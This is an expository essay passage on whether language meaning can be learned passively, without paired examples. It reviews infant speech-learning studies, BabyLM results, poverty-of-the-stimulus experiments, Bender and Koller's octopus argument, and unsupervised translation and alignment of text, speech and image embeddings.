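DenseAV, which Mark Hamilton and colleagues described in *Separating the "Chirp" from the "Chat"* (2024), learns to connect the word "dog" to a dog using sound and pictures, without any text. Even a perfect score on the vocabulary test would not show that a model can make this connection.

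DenseAV divides an image into small patches and a recording into short slices, and calculates how similar every patch is to every slice. It takes the highest similarity for each slice and averages these over the recording to get one score. It is trained like the head-camera models, but with sound in place of transcripts. A recording that mentions a dog can score highly only if some part of the picture matches that part of the sound. After training, the same similarities show which region of a picture goes with a spoken word.

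A picture of a dog can match the sound of barking as well as the spoken word "dog". Hamilton and colleagues had DenseAV compute two separate sets of similarities between sounds and images. During training, one came to respond mainly to spoken words and the other to sounds that objects make, although nobody had labelled which recordings contained speech. The audio and image encoders had also been pretrained without text or labels.

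DenseAV learned everyday sounds from videos, but the main reservation is that it learned words largely from Places Audio, a collection of about 400,000 recordings of people describing photographs. People asked to describe a picture nearly always talk about what is in it, whereas parents in the head-camera recordings usually talked about something else. DenseAV therefore shows that a learner can learn words without transcripts when speech and pictures match closely, but not that it could learn the same words from ordinary home video.

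Later work has made the sound more realistic. In *Seeing Speech and Sound*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model on speech mixed with other noises, so it had to simultaneously locate what a speaker was naming and what was making the other noise. Like DenseAV, it finds things in a scene but does not learn what a whole sentence means.

### Babies who learned from people but not from recordings

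In *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (2003), Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu tested whether babies can learn unfamiliar speech sounds from recordings. They began with 32 nine-month-olds from English-speaking American families. Half of the babies attended twelve 25-minute sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with toys. The other half had similar sessions in English.

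The researchers then tested whether the babies could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English does not distinguish. Each baby heard one sound repeatedly, and a toy lit up if the baby turned towards it when the sound changed. The babies who had met Mandarin speakers were right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for the others. Chance was 50 percent.

Another 32 babies heard the same amount of Mandarin in recordings of the same speakers. Half of the babies got pictures with the sound, and half got sound only. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English.

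But each group had only 16 babies, and five hours is a short time to learn. Other experiments show that babies can learn something from recordings. Jessica Maye, Janet Werker and LouAnn Gerken (2002) played six- and eight-month-olds a range of syllables between two similar sounds for less than three minutes. Babies who mostly heard syllables near the two ends of the range later distinguished the sounds better than babies who mostly heard syllables from the middle.

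Company can also help children learn from a screen. Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl (2018) let nine-month-olds start clips of a Mandarin speaker by touching a screen. The babies' brain responses showed signs of learning the sounds if another baby was with them, but not if they used the screen alone. Roseberry and colleagues (2014) found that toddlers learned new verbs from a live video call but not from a recording of someone else's call. Children can therefore learn language through a screen, and a partner who responds seems to help.

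Children can also learn some words without taking part in the conversation. Nameera Akhtar and colleagues (2001) found that two-year-olds could learn a new word for an object by overhearing two adults use it.

None of this shows that recordings lack the necessary information. Kuhl and colleagues' recordings contained the two consonants, but the babies did not learn from them, perhaps because a person on a screen held their attention less well. A machine doesn't have this problem, because its training procedure processes every second of a recording. The sound units in speech language models are direct evidence that a machine can learn many distinctions in pronunciation from recordings alone, although it needs far more than five hours of audio.

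The experiments are more relevant to learning what words mean, because a live speaker can name whatever the baby is looking at. Barbara Conboy and colleagues (2015) found that babies who looked back and forth more often between a Spanish-speaking tutor and a toy showed stronger brain signs of having learned Spanish sounds. A machine could also use a speaker's gaze, but only if the camera recorded both the speaker's face and what the speaker was looking at.

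## What language models learn from text alone

Text removes the main obstacle that speech models face, because writers have already separated the words and spelled each one the same way every time. A model still has to learn how words combine and what they mean. Models trained on very little text, and nothing else, learn how words combine much better than they learn what words mean. Researchers still disagree about how much meaning a model can learn from any amount of text.

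### How prediction teaches grammar

Suppose a model is given "The keys to the old cabinet that my brother repaired last summer" and must predict whether the next word is "is" or "are". The correct word is "are" because the subject is "keys", which is eleven words back, with three singular nouns in between. A model that uses the nearest noun might give "are" a probability of 10 percent, for an error of −ln 0.1 = 2.30, while one that tracks the subject might give it 90 percent, for an error of 0.11. Training therefore favours parameters that carry the subject's number across the intervening words.

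Training only weakly favors learning that a verb agrees with its subject, because matching the verb to the nearest noun usually works. If the nearest noun has the same number as the subject in 95 percent of sentences, a model that follows it with 95 percent confidence has an average loss of 0.20 on verbs marked for number. A model that is right 99 percent of the time, with matching confidence, has a loss of 0.06. If one token in twenty is such a verb, learning the real rule lowers the overall loss by only 0.007. Only one sentence in twenty distinguishes the rule from the shortcut, which helps to explain why models need so much text.

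Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2019) found out how one LSTM, an older kind of language model, made verbs agree with their subjects. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory, which in this model consisted of 1,300 numbers. Two of those numbers, one for singular subjects and one for plural, changed at the subject and held their value until the verb. Disabling either one made the model much worse at agreement when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. The model had been trained only to predict words in Wikipedia, with no labels marking subjects. Most current models are transformers, which can draw on any earlier word directly and learn how much weight to give each one.

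The most common grammar test, BLiMP, works like the speech tests but uses written sentences. Its 67,000 pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike", cover twelve areas of English grammar.

### A child's words and a model's words

Estimates of how many words a child hears by the age of five range from 6 to 60 million, according to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3 was trained on more than 10 trillion words. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need about a million years to hear that many.

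The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard 100-million-word collection includes 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. The rest is adult dialogue and simple encyclopedia articles. Entrants may use other text if they keep to the word limit. Since 2025, models may go through their training text only about ten times.

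Training at this scale takes little computation. GPT-BERT won in 2024, and the organizers' version of it has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training it took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thirty-millionth of the computation used to train Llama 3 405B.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, collected the BLiMP scores of the winners and of a plain GPT-2, an early OpenAI design that only predicts the next token:

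| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a baseline | 66% | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 81% | 86% |
| AMLM-Hard Decay, winner in 2025 | 71% | – |
| Simple Diffusion, winner in 2025 | – | 77% |

(For GPT-BERT on 10 million words, Bazin and colleagues give 81 percent in their text but 71 in their table.)

Individual people choose the expected sentence just under 90 percent of the time, and the majority choice among them is right 96 percent of the time. The best model came within about four points of a typical person. However, the highest-scoring models learn partly or entirely by filling in missing words, using the words on both sides of the gap. Models trained only to predict the next token, which is closer to hearing sentences as they unfold, still scored about 15 points below a typical person after 100 million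 words.

The lower scores in 2025 don't mean the field went backwards, because earlier entrants could repeat their data as often as they liked, and the prizes depend on an average over several tasks, not on BLiMP alone. When the organizers retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit, its best version had a higher overall average than every new entry in the 100-million-word track. Charpentier and colleagues also found no strong relationship between computation and overall performance among models trained only on text. With so little training text, the training method seems to matter more than extra computation.

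The 2026 competition added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the track's best grammar scores by September were 80.75 percent for English, 81.70 for Dutch and 78.60 for Chinese. Each language has its own test, so the scores don't show which language is easiest to learn.

The model that ranked first overall when its developers submitted it was trained with help from a much larger one. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a 3-billion-parameter assistant to shorten the English texts, remove filler words such as "uh", and translate the results into Dutch and Chinese, which raised the smaller model's average over all tasks by 2.7 points. Joining neighbouring lines into longer passages had already raised the average by 6.3 points, because many lines were as short as "Right." and meant little on their own. This simpler step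 doesn't require a larger model, but nearly all of its gain came on tasks for which the model received extra training.

BabyLM also tested, on a small scale, whether interaction helps. In 2025 a separate track let models write text and receive corrections or scores from a larger model. The winner completed stories, and a version of Llama graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no model in that track outperformed the models in the text-only track with the same word limit. This shows that feedback from a larger model doesn't always help, but it is weak evidence against the value of conversation because only four teams took part and the methods were new.

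### Is a child's input too poor to learn from?

Noam Chomsky argued that children's experience of language fits many possible grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same one. He concluded that something inborn must rule out the others. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

The English yes/no question is the standard example of grammar that children seem to get right with little evidence. To turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?", a child could move the first "is" to the front or move the "is" that belongs to the main clause. Both rules work here, but they give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake that children consistently avoid from about four and a half. Yet by one count, fewer than 0.1 percent of the sentences adults say to children could show them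 which rule is right.

At five words a sentence, fifty million words make ten million sentences, so even 0.1 percent of them is 10,000 examples. The dispute is therefore about whether a learner can use such scattered examples, and whether it can learn the rule indirectly from other constructions.

Yang and colleagues tested the second possibility by training transformers on text that resembled a child's experience but had the direct examples removed. They then tested the models on questions and three other constructions that linguists use in this argument. "Islands" are phrases that a question word can't be moved out of, as in the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" "Binding" restricts who "himself" can refer to, and rules out "The boy said the girl likes himself". The third construction is "wanna", which English speakers can substitute for "want to" in "Who do you want to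 kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?"

For comparison, they trained a 5-gram model, which only counts sequences of up to five words. They also tested the original GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 7 billion words.

| | 5-gram, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million (direct examples left in) | Original GPT-2 |
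|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60.7% | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Islands | 58.3% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Binding | 45.3% | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | 77.4% | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

The transformers were above chance on all four after 10 million words without direct examples, and Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that inborn syntax isn't the only route to such knowledge. That conclusion seems too strong for questions and "wanna". The 5-gram model doesn't represent clauses, yet it did as well or better on both, so the transformers could have got those scores from local word patterns. The evidence from islands is stronger, and so is the evidence from binding at 100 million words, where the transformers scored 73.1 percent and the 5-gram model scored 43.4.

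Leaving the direct examples in the training text made no consistent difference. The researchers also tried three ways to give the models a more human starting point. They trained one model on nested brackets before English, made another follow the grammatical structure of each sentence, and gave a third a short memory that lengthened during training. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but didn't reliably help with the disputed constructions.

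Bazin and colleagues reject the claim, made by some psychologists and philosophers, that BabyLM refutes Chomsky's argument. They cite an experiment in which a transformer trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children chose the main-clause rule for questions only 26 percent of the time. They also object that the BabyLM models go through their data several times, as critics had said of the head-camera models. But they don't think the results prove that children need inborn grammar, since a better general-purpose learner might still succeed. Wilcox (2025) and the competition's other organizers think the first BabyLM showed that a model can learn robust generalizations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible means.

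The limit on how many words a person hears matters much less for a machine. The original GPT-2 had more than a hundred times as much text as a five-year-old has heard. It scored 79 percent on questions, while the smaller models scored near chance. GPT-2 learned by prediction alone, so post-training doesn't explain its score. GPT-5.4 scored over 90 percent on all nine of the benchmark's categories, but it is a finished assistant, so post-training may have contributed. Gold's theorem doesn't rule out these results, because choosing the better of two sentences doesn't require identifying English exactly. But more text doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 did badly on "wanna" because people rarely write the word.

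### Languages no human could learn

Some linguists consider experiments like these irrelevant to how people learn language. They argue that a model's success with English reveals little if the model would just as easily learn a language that no child could. Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers reported in 2020 that neural networks did learn such languages easily.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim by training GPT-2 models on the BabyLM text and on altered versions of it. Some versions had their words shuffled or reversed. In another, the marker for a singular or plural verb came exactly four words after the verb, although no known language has a rule that requires counting words. The models learned ordinary English most efficiently.

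*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies that several of the altered languages were almost as easy to learn as English, and that the hardest were random shuffles. Shuffling makes text less predictable for any learner, so a model would have more difficulty with it even without a human-like preference.

Studies of more languages have strengthened the critics' case. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that models did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. A model might do better on an altered version of one language than on the unaltered version of another. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that models often did better on the impossible version of a single language, and that each real language resembled its own altered versions more than it resembled other real languages.

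Some evidence points the other way, but it is thin. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a GPT-2 model reached a loss of 0.83 on natural language, compared with 1.81 on a reversed version and 1.63 on a version with an odd-or-even rule for negation. These figures come from a single training run for each language. The result for reversed text is also puzzling, because a text and its exact reverse contain the same information, so an ideal predictor would have the same total loss on both. Any gap must come from the model's limits or from how the text was prepared.

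*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes refining models until they better separate possible languages from impossible ones, then studying what made the difference. Today's models are therefore weak evidence about children. But a passive learner doesn't need to share a child's preferences or memory to learn English.

### Good grammar with little knowledge of the world

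BabyLM also tests models on everyday facts about objects, places and people. In the EWoK test, a model must pick the sentence that makes sense from a pair of grammatical sentences. In 2025 the models scored within a few points of 50 percent, which is chance, even when they did well on BLiMP. Models seem to learn much of English grammar from a hundred million words, but very little about the world.

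This could simply be because a model encounters subject-verb agreement in nearly every sentence, but may read only a few times that ice is slippery. Bender and Koller's argument is more radical, because it implies that part of meaning would be missing however much the model read.

### The octopus and the bear

The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could make small talk with an islander but couldn't help her when she asked how to fight off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller attribute its success at small talk to the islander, who took its replies to mean something. When she described a coconut catapult, for example, "Cool idea, great job!" was a good answer even though the octopus didn't know what a coconut was.

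Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and its answers were useless. Later in 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen tried the same prompt on GPT-3, a much larger text-only model, and got sensible suggestions. The octopus had read only two people's messages, while GPT-3 had read a large part of the internet, where people describe bear attacks and how to survive them. So at least some of the failure came from having too little text. But giving useful advice doesn't show that a model could recognize a bear, and Bender and Koller were concerned with that link between word and thing.

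Bender and Koller's other example assumes plenty of data. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but is never shown any of it running. They say it would be unfair to expect this model to execute a program, since nothing in its data shows what programs do. They add, however, that real code often contains tests that specify what result a function should give, and these provide some information about meaning.

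Charles Jin and Martin Rinard (2024) studied a case with that kind of help by training a transformer on small programs that steer a robot around a grid, each preceded by examples of the grid before and after the program ran. As the model improved at predicting programs, the robot's intermediate positions became easier to read from the model's internal state, although the training text never listed them. The before-and-after examples were also text, but they described the state of a world, which the islanders' small talk seldom did.

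### What a learner can get from assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), by William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, examines how much a learner could infer about meaning from clues such as assertions in code. The line "assert x == y", for example, reveals that two expressions have the same value, but not what that value is. In the paper's proofs, a learner can ask whether any two expressions are equal in a given context. To emulate meaning, it must assign the same internal label to expressions exactly when they mean the same thing.

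This is possible if every expression has one fixed value. To label an expression, the learner goes through a standard list of expressions and picks the first one equal to it. "3 + 4" and "10 − 3" might both get the label "7". The learner could do arithmetic with these labels, but it would need other text to learn that a week has 7 days.

The method fails when values depend on a context the learner can't fully inspect. For example, the expression "n is less than M", where M is a hidden number, agrees with the expression "true" for every n if M is infinite. If M is a million and one, the two agree for the first million values of n and then differ. The next value the learner checks could always be the first where they differ, so no finite number of questions can establish that the expressions mean the same.

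People don't speak languages designed to hide such a number, and the surrounding text usually makes clear who "I" refers to, so the impossibility result is a warning about the worst case. But the positive result is too optimistic for a passive learner, which can't ask which expressions are equal and has only the comparisons that people happened to write down.

### Traces of what speakers intended

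People's reasons for writing affect what they write next. Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model can therefore improve its predictions by inferring a writer's beliefs and goals. Someone who has written two paragraphs about a broken kettle probably wants a refund, for example, and a model that infers this will predict the third paragraph better. Bender and Koller defined meaning through a speaker's intent. Andreas's argument is a reply to them that uses the same definition, because text contains evidence of the intent even though the intent itself is never in the text.

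A 2025 study bears on how much text a model needs to use that evidence. Raha Askari and colleagues tested BabyLM models on Gricean maxims, the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what people expect from a cooperative speaker, such as relevant and truthful answers. If someone asks whether you liked a film and you praise the popcorn, you have broken one of these expectations, and the listener can guess that you didn't like the film. Charpentier and colleagues report that the models improved with scale, but those trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

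The models improve, so text seems to contain useful evidence about speakers' intentions. A child has heard fewer words than the models have read, but has also seen faces and found out what happens when a question gets the wrong answer. Comparing children with models can't show which of these advantages matters.

### Colours, places and the sense of touch

A model might also recover meaning from the relations between words. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how text-only models arrange colour words with how similar the colours look to people. The two arrangements were significantly alike, more so for warm colours than for cool ones. A learner can discover that red is closer to orange than to green without seeing any colours, because the way people use the words reflects this.

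Text also contains information about where places are, because people tend to mention neighbouring cities together. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of about 40,000 places to Llama 2, a text-only model, and fitted a simple formula that converted its internal state into latitude and longitude. The formula explained about nine-tenths of the variation in the locations of places it had not been fitted to. It did much worse within New York City.

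Gurnee and Tegmark had to supply true coordinates to fit the formula. The model had the distances between places roughly right, but somebody else had to specify which way was north. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) found that a model can need little help to connect what it knows to outside values like these. They showed GPT-3 a few dozen examples that linked colour names to numerical colour codes, or words such as "left" to positions in a grid written out as text. It could then often handle colours and directions that were not among the examples. It also succeeded when they rotated the whole grid but failed when they assigned the words at random, so it was using relations it already knew. Whether a learner could make the connection with no examples is a separate problem.

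Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from language models, including the text-only GPT-3.5. Agreement was strongest for qualities that don't depend on the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. It was weaker for sight, smell and the other senses, and weakest for movement, such as how much a concept involves the hands or feet. This pattern would be expected if text contains a lot of information about how people judge things but little about how it feels to handle them. The models had already been post-trained as assistants, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

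Text-only models may have some sensory knowledge that doesn't show by default. Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung (2025) prompted such models to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described. This made the models' internal representations more like those of systems trained on images or sound.

A model can predict its data accurately without finding the structure behind it. In another experiment from 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on a huge number of planetary orbits, and it predicted them well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law, which Yudkowsky's superintelligence was supposed to find in three frames. They also implied different laws for different groups of solar systems.

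### Learning what follows from what

Entailment is the relation between "Ann owns a poodle" and "Ann owns a dog", where the first can't be true unless the second is. Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in 2022 that an ideal language model would contain enough information to recover it, provided that speakers never waste words. Such a speaker has no reason to add "Ann owns a dog" after "Ann owns a poodle", just as there is no reason to say "Ann owns a dog" twice. So a sentence x entails a sentence y if

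P(y after x) / P(stop after x) = P(y after y) / P(stop after y).

Both sides measure how likely a speaker is to add y instead of stopping, and the right-hand side measures this when y is certainly redundant.

Merrill and colleagues tested this on real models in 2024. The probabilities did help to identify entailments, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. Sentences entailed by the preceding text were more likely than the theory allowed. Real speakers repeat themselves, sum up and spell out consequences much more than the speakers in the proof do. The models had still learned something about entailment from text.

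## Matching languages, or words and images, without paired examples

A model trained on enough text can represent much of how words relate to one another, even if it can't link any of them to what they refer to. Those relations might be enough to match two languages, or words and pictures, without paired examples. A learner could then translate an unknown language by comparing it with only a separate library of English. Bender and Koller's octopus never had the data to make that kind of comparison.

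### Little information but a huge search

There are 1000!, or about 4 × 10^2567, ways to match 1,000 words one to one with 1,000 others. As with matching words to meanings, picking out the right one takes little information, here

log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,530 bits,

or about a kilobyte. But no computer could try all the mappings. With just 25 words there are already about 1.6 × 10^25.

A puzzle with many possible solutions can still be easy to solve. In a newspaper cryptogram, each letter stands for another, which allows 26! ≈ 4 × 10^26 keys, yet people solve these puzzles by hand because a partly correct key gives partly readable text. Someone who has found T and E can see "T_E" and guess the H. With a modern cipher, a key that is wrong in a single bit gives text that looks random. Whether a learner with limited computing power can match two languages therefore depends largely on whether a partly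 correct match looks better than a random one.

### How unsupervised translation works

Unsupervised translation is translation learned from separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences and no dictionary. The best-known method has three steps.

First, software builds a map of each language. It gives every word a list of perhaps 300 numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts the lists so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. On the English map, "dog" ends up near "cat" and far from "Tuesday". On the French map, "chien" ends up near "chat" and far from "mardi". The two maps have similar shapes but unrelated orientations.

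The second step rotates one map onto the other. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an early approach in which a program called a discriminator tries to tell which language each embedding came from. The method adjusts one language's embeddings until the discriminator can no longer tell. This gives a rough alignment, from which the software collects pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbours. If the columns of X and Y hold the embeddings of those pairs, the rotation W that makes WX as close as possible to Y has an exact solution:

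W = UVᵀ,

where U and V come from a standard decomposition of the matrix YXᵀ. The better rotation gives better pairs, and the process repeats. A rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 adjustable numbers however many words there are, so the method never has to search through the possible dictionaries.

The third step, back-translation, moves from words to sentences. The software takes a real French sentence, translates it into clumsy English with the current system, and trains a model to recover the original French from that translation. Since the target sentence is real, the model learns to write proper French. The software then does the same in the other direction, and each round produces better translations for the next round of training.

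In 2017, Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues used the first two steps to translate single words. The method's first choice was right for about 82 percent of English words translated into Spanish, which matched the accuracy of a similar method that started from 5,000 dictionary entries. For Chinese, it was right about 33 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the method with a dictionary.

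The method did much worse with other languages. In 2018, Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that it matched almost no words correctly between English and Finnish or Estonian. Finnish and Estonian use word endings where English uses separate words, so their maps have different shapes from the English one. The method also failed between English and Spanish when the two collections of text covered different subjects. In 2020, Kelly Marchisio, Kevin Duh and Philipp Koehn reported similar problems with translating whole sentences, and found that different scripts also made the results worse.

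A few clues, such as words spelled the same in both languages, can help a lot, but an alien language would have no such words. When Søgaard and colleagues started from these words, accuracy for Finnish rose from almost zero to about 28 percent.

Researchers have also aligned maps of speech with maps of text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes the results as robust, though worse than those from methods that use matched examples. This could let a passive learner combine recordings with text without the transcripts that the speech systems described earlier needed.

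### A theorem inspired by whales

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when translation without paired examples is possible in principle. Several of them belong to Project CETI, which aims to understand sperm whale communication. Whale calls probably share little structure with English, and whales don't talk about many of the things people do, so the theory doesn't assume that the two collections resemble each other.

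It does assume that the calls are available as text and that the learner can judge how plausible any English translation is, perhaps with a language model. The learner considers a fixed family of translators, one of which is correct, and each translator must give different calls different translations. The learner chooses the translator that makes the whole collection of translations most plausible.

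Goldwasser and colleagues used GPT-3 to show how improbable text can reveal a translation mistake. In one imagined translation, a whale returns from a reef and mentions that there were a lot of sea turtles there. Replacing "reef" with "ocean basin" in only the first paragraph makes the text about 10,000 times less probable. Making the replacement throughout still makes it about 1,000 times less probable, presumably because GPT-3 has learned that turtles don't live at such depths.

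Their first theorem treats a language as a network of facts, such as which animals eat which. The English network has n animals, each involved in d facts on average, and the unknown language describes r of the same animals. α measures how far the two networks agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. After m sentences, the share of wrong translations is, with 99 percent probability, at most a constant times

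log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m).

Reading a hundred times as many sentences makes the second term ten times smaller. The first term doesn't depend on m, because some ambiguities remain however much the learner reads. If two fish eat the same things and have the same predators, no number of sentences about who eats whom will show which is the salmon. But the first term shrinks as d grows, since fewer animals fit the same description when the language includes more detail about each one. This is why a more complex language can be easier to translate. Greater complexity can also make up for a lack of common ground, though d has to be four times as large if α falls by half.

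The second theorem relies on sentences that make no sense in either language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and doesn't need the unknown language to have any particular structure. A wrong translator will eventually turn a sensible sentence into nonsense. Suppose a tenth of possible sentences are nonsense, and a translator gets half of its sentences wrong. Each new sentence then has a 5 percent chance of showing that the translator is wrong. In this simplified picture, a little over 115,000 sentences would be enough to rule out practically every translator that bad, even if there were 1000! candidates.

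These results are about information and don't put a limit on how much computation is needed to find the best translator. One of the experiments matched networks of 9 and 10 items, so there were only 3.6 million possible mappings. Goldwasser and colleagues say that their two models of language aren't meant to be realistic. The theorems are a good reason to think that rich recordings could determine a translation, but they don't show that a learner with limited computing power could find it.

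### Translations hidden in ordinary text

Large language models translate well although they aren't trained mainly on translations. This is weaker evidence that languages can be matched without paired examples than it would be if the training data contained no translated pairs. In 2023, Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster found more than 30 million such pairs in the training data of PaLM, a Google model. Versions trained without these pairs could still translate to some extent.

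Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, searched three web collections for translations as short as a single word. Fewer than 5 percent of the documents contained accidental English–Chinese text. In the Chinese part of one collection, only about 2,500 documents had a whole sentence next to its translation, while nearly 2 million had a translated word or phrase, such as a newspaper's name in both languages.

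They then trained BLOOM, an open multilingual model, further on each kind of text and, for comparison, on the same number of random examples. The scores below rate the 560-million-parameter version's translations from Chinese into English on a standard measure of quality, where higher is better. It scored 53.6 before the extra training.

| Accidental bilingual text | Score | Score with random text |
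|---|---|---|
| Sentences with translations | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| Words or phrases with translations | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Related text in both languages, not translated | 59.0 | 58.4 |

Translated words helped almost as much as translated sentences in one direction, and more in the other. This may explain why PaLM could still translate after sentence pairs were removed from its training data. But the experiment can't show what share of a large model's translation ability comes from accidental translations, because BLOOM could already translate a little.

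Fu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch. When they removed each language from the other's training text, they found only a slight sign of translation ability, which they attribute to shared symbols such as digits and to the model using the same parameters for both languages. They didn't have the resources to train these models fully, and the models never produced readable translations, so a larger model might learn much more from the same kind of text.

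Balashov (2025), in *Translation in the Wild*, thinks that large models do match languages without paired examples. He distinguishes "local" learning, which uses translations that appear close together, from "global" learning, which connects separate texts on the same subject. A German article about volcanoes and an English one may never appear in the same stretch of training text, but a model can predict both more efficiently by using the same internal computations. He argues that nearby translations are too rare to explain how well models translate. His hypothesis is plausible, but rare examples can matter a great deal, as the Finnish result shows.

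### Translating between two models' embeddings

Researchers can avoid accidental translations by matching embeddings instead of words. A text embedding model turns a whole passage into a list of numbers, and two such models give the same passage completely different lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates one model's lists into the other's without using any passage that both models have processed.

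It uses discriminators, as in word translation, and adds two checks. An embedding translated there and back should return to where it started, and passages that were close together should stay close. Most tests used a million passages of 64 tokens on each side.

To test the result, they translated the embedding of a new passage and looked for the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings from the other model. The nearest one was correct between 82 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs shared an underlying design and were already so similar that they needed no translation, but the range was the same for the other pairs.

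The method is fragile. It works only from some random starting points, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best attempt. Removing any one of the main parts they tested reduced accuracy to zero. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92 percent with a million passages from the first model, 81 percent with 50,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, accuracy for some pairs fell to 1 percent.

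Later methods seem more reliable. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports nearly perfect average alignment for its own method and for *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a simpler successor that uses only linear transformations.

These results show that two systems trained on similar English text organize it in similar ways. Such systems have much more in common than English and an unknown language do. The results were worse with CLIP, which learned from images as well as text. Translations between CLIP's text embeddings and those of ordinary text models were correct between 0 and 72 percent of the time.

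### Matching pictures to words

Matching text with images is closer to what a passive learner needs to connect words to the world. In *Unsupervised Vision-and-Language Pre-training Without Parallel Images and Captions* (2020), Li, You and colleagues trained a model on separate images and text, and it did almost as well as one trained on captioned images. But an object detector had labelled the things in each picture, so the detector supplied many of the model's word–image links.

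Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, removed those links. For each category, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many pictures and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several phrases naming it. They looked for the matching of pictures to names that made the distances between categories agree best across the two models. If cats look more like dogs than like aeroplanes, and "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "aeroplane", that supports the right match.

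With ten categories, a computer can check all 3.6 million matchings. The best vision model, DINOv2, had learned from images without any text. It reached 80 percent accuracy on one set of pictures and 100 percent on another, compared with 10 percent for random matching.

Finding the best matching was essential because, unlike in a cryptogram, a nearly optimal answer could be mostly wrong. In one comparison where the best matching was entirely correct, two faster methods that found only a fairly good matching got 34 and 38 percent of the categories right. The computation that Schnaus and colleagues' method needs grows with the fifth power of the number of categories, so 1,000 categories would take about 10 million times as much computation as 40, the largest number for which the method provably found the best matching.

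They got good results with some larger sets, but they had used the correct matching to choose categories that the two models represented similarly. A learner starting from nothing couldn't do that. People had also sorted the pictures into categories. When software grouped the pictures instead, the best combination of models labelled 51 percent of them correctly. That is the fairest estimate of what a passive learner could do with this method, though the learner still had to know that there were ten groups and what they were called.

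*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* goes further by generating pictures from captions. Without any paired examples, the pictures show roughly the right kind of object and scene, and adding up to 100 pairs improves the details. Video of everyday life contains far more than 100 moments when somebody names what is in view. A learner might therefore do most of the matching using the overall similarity between text and images, then use those moments to resolve what remains unclear. However, these experiments used photographs and written captions, not video.

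### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on the same internal representation, whether they learn from text or images, because their data come from the same world. If this is right, matching without paired examples should become easier as models improve.

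Part of the evidence comes from a test in which Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture and of each caption. If the models organize the world in the same way, the two sets of neighbours should overlap. The overlap expected by chance is about 1 percent. More capable language models showed more overlap, but the highest figure was only about 16 percent.

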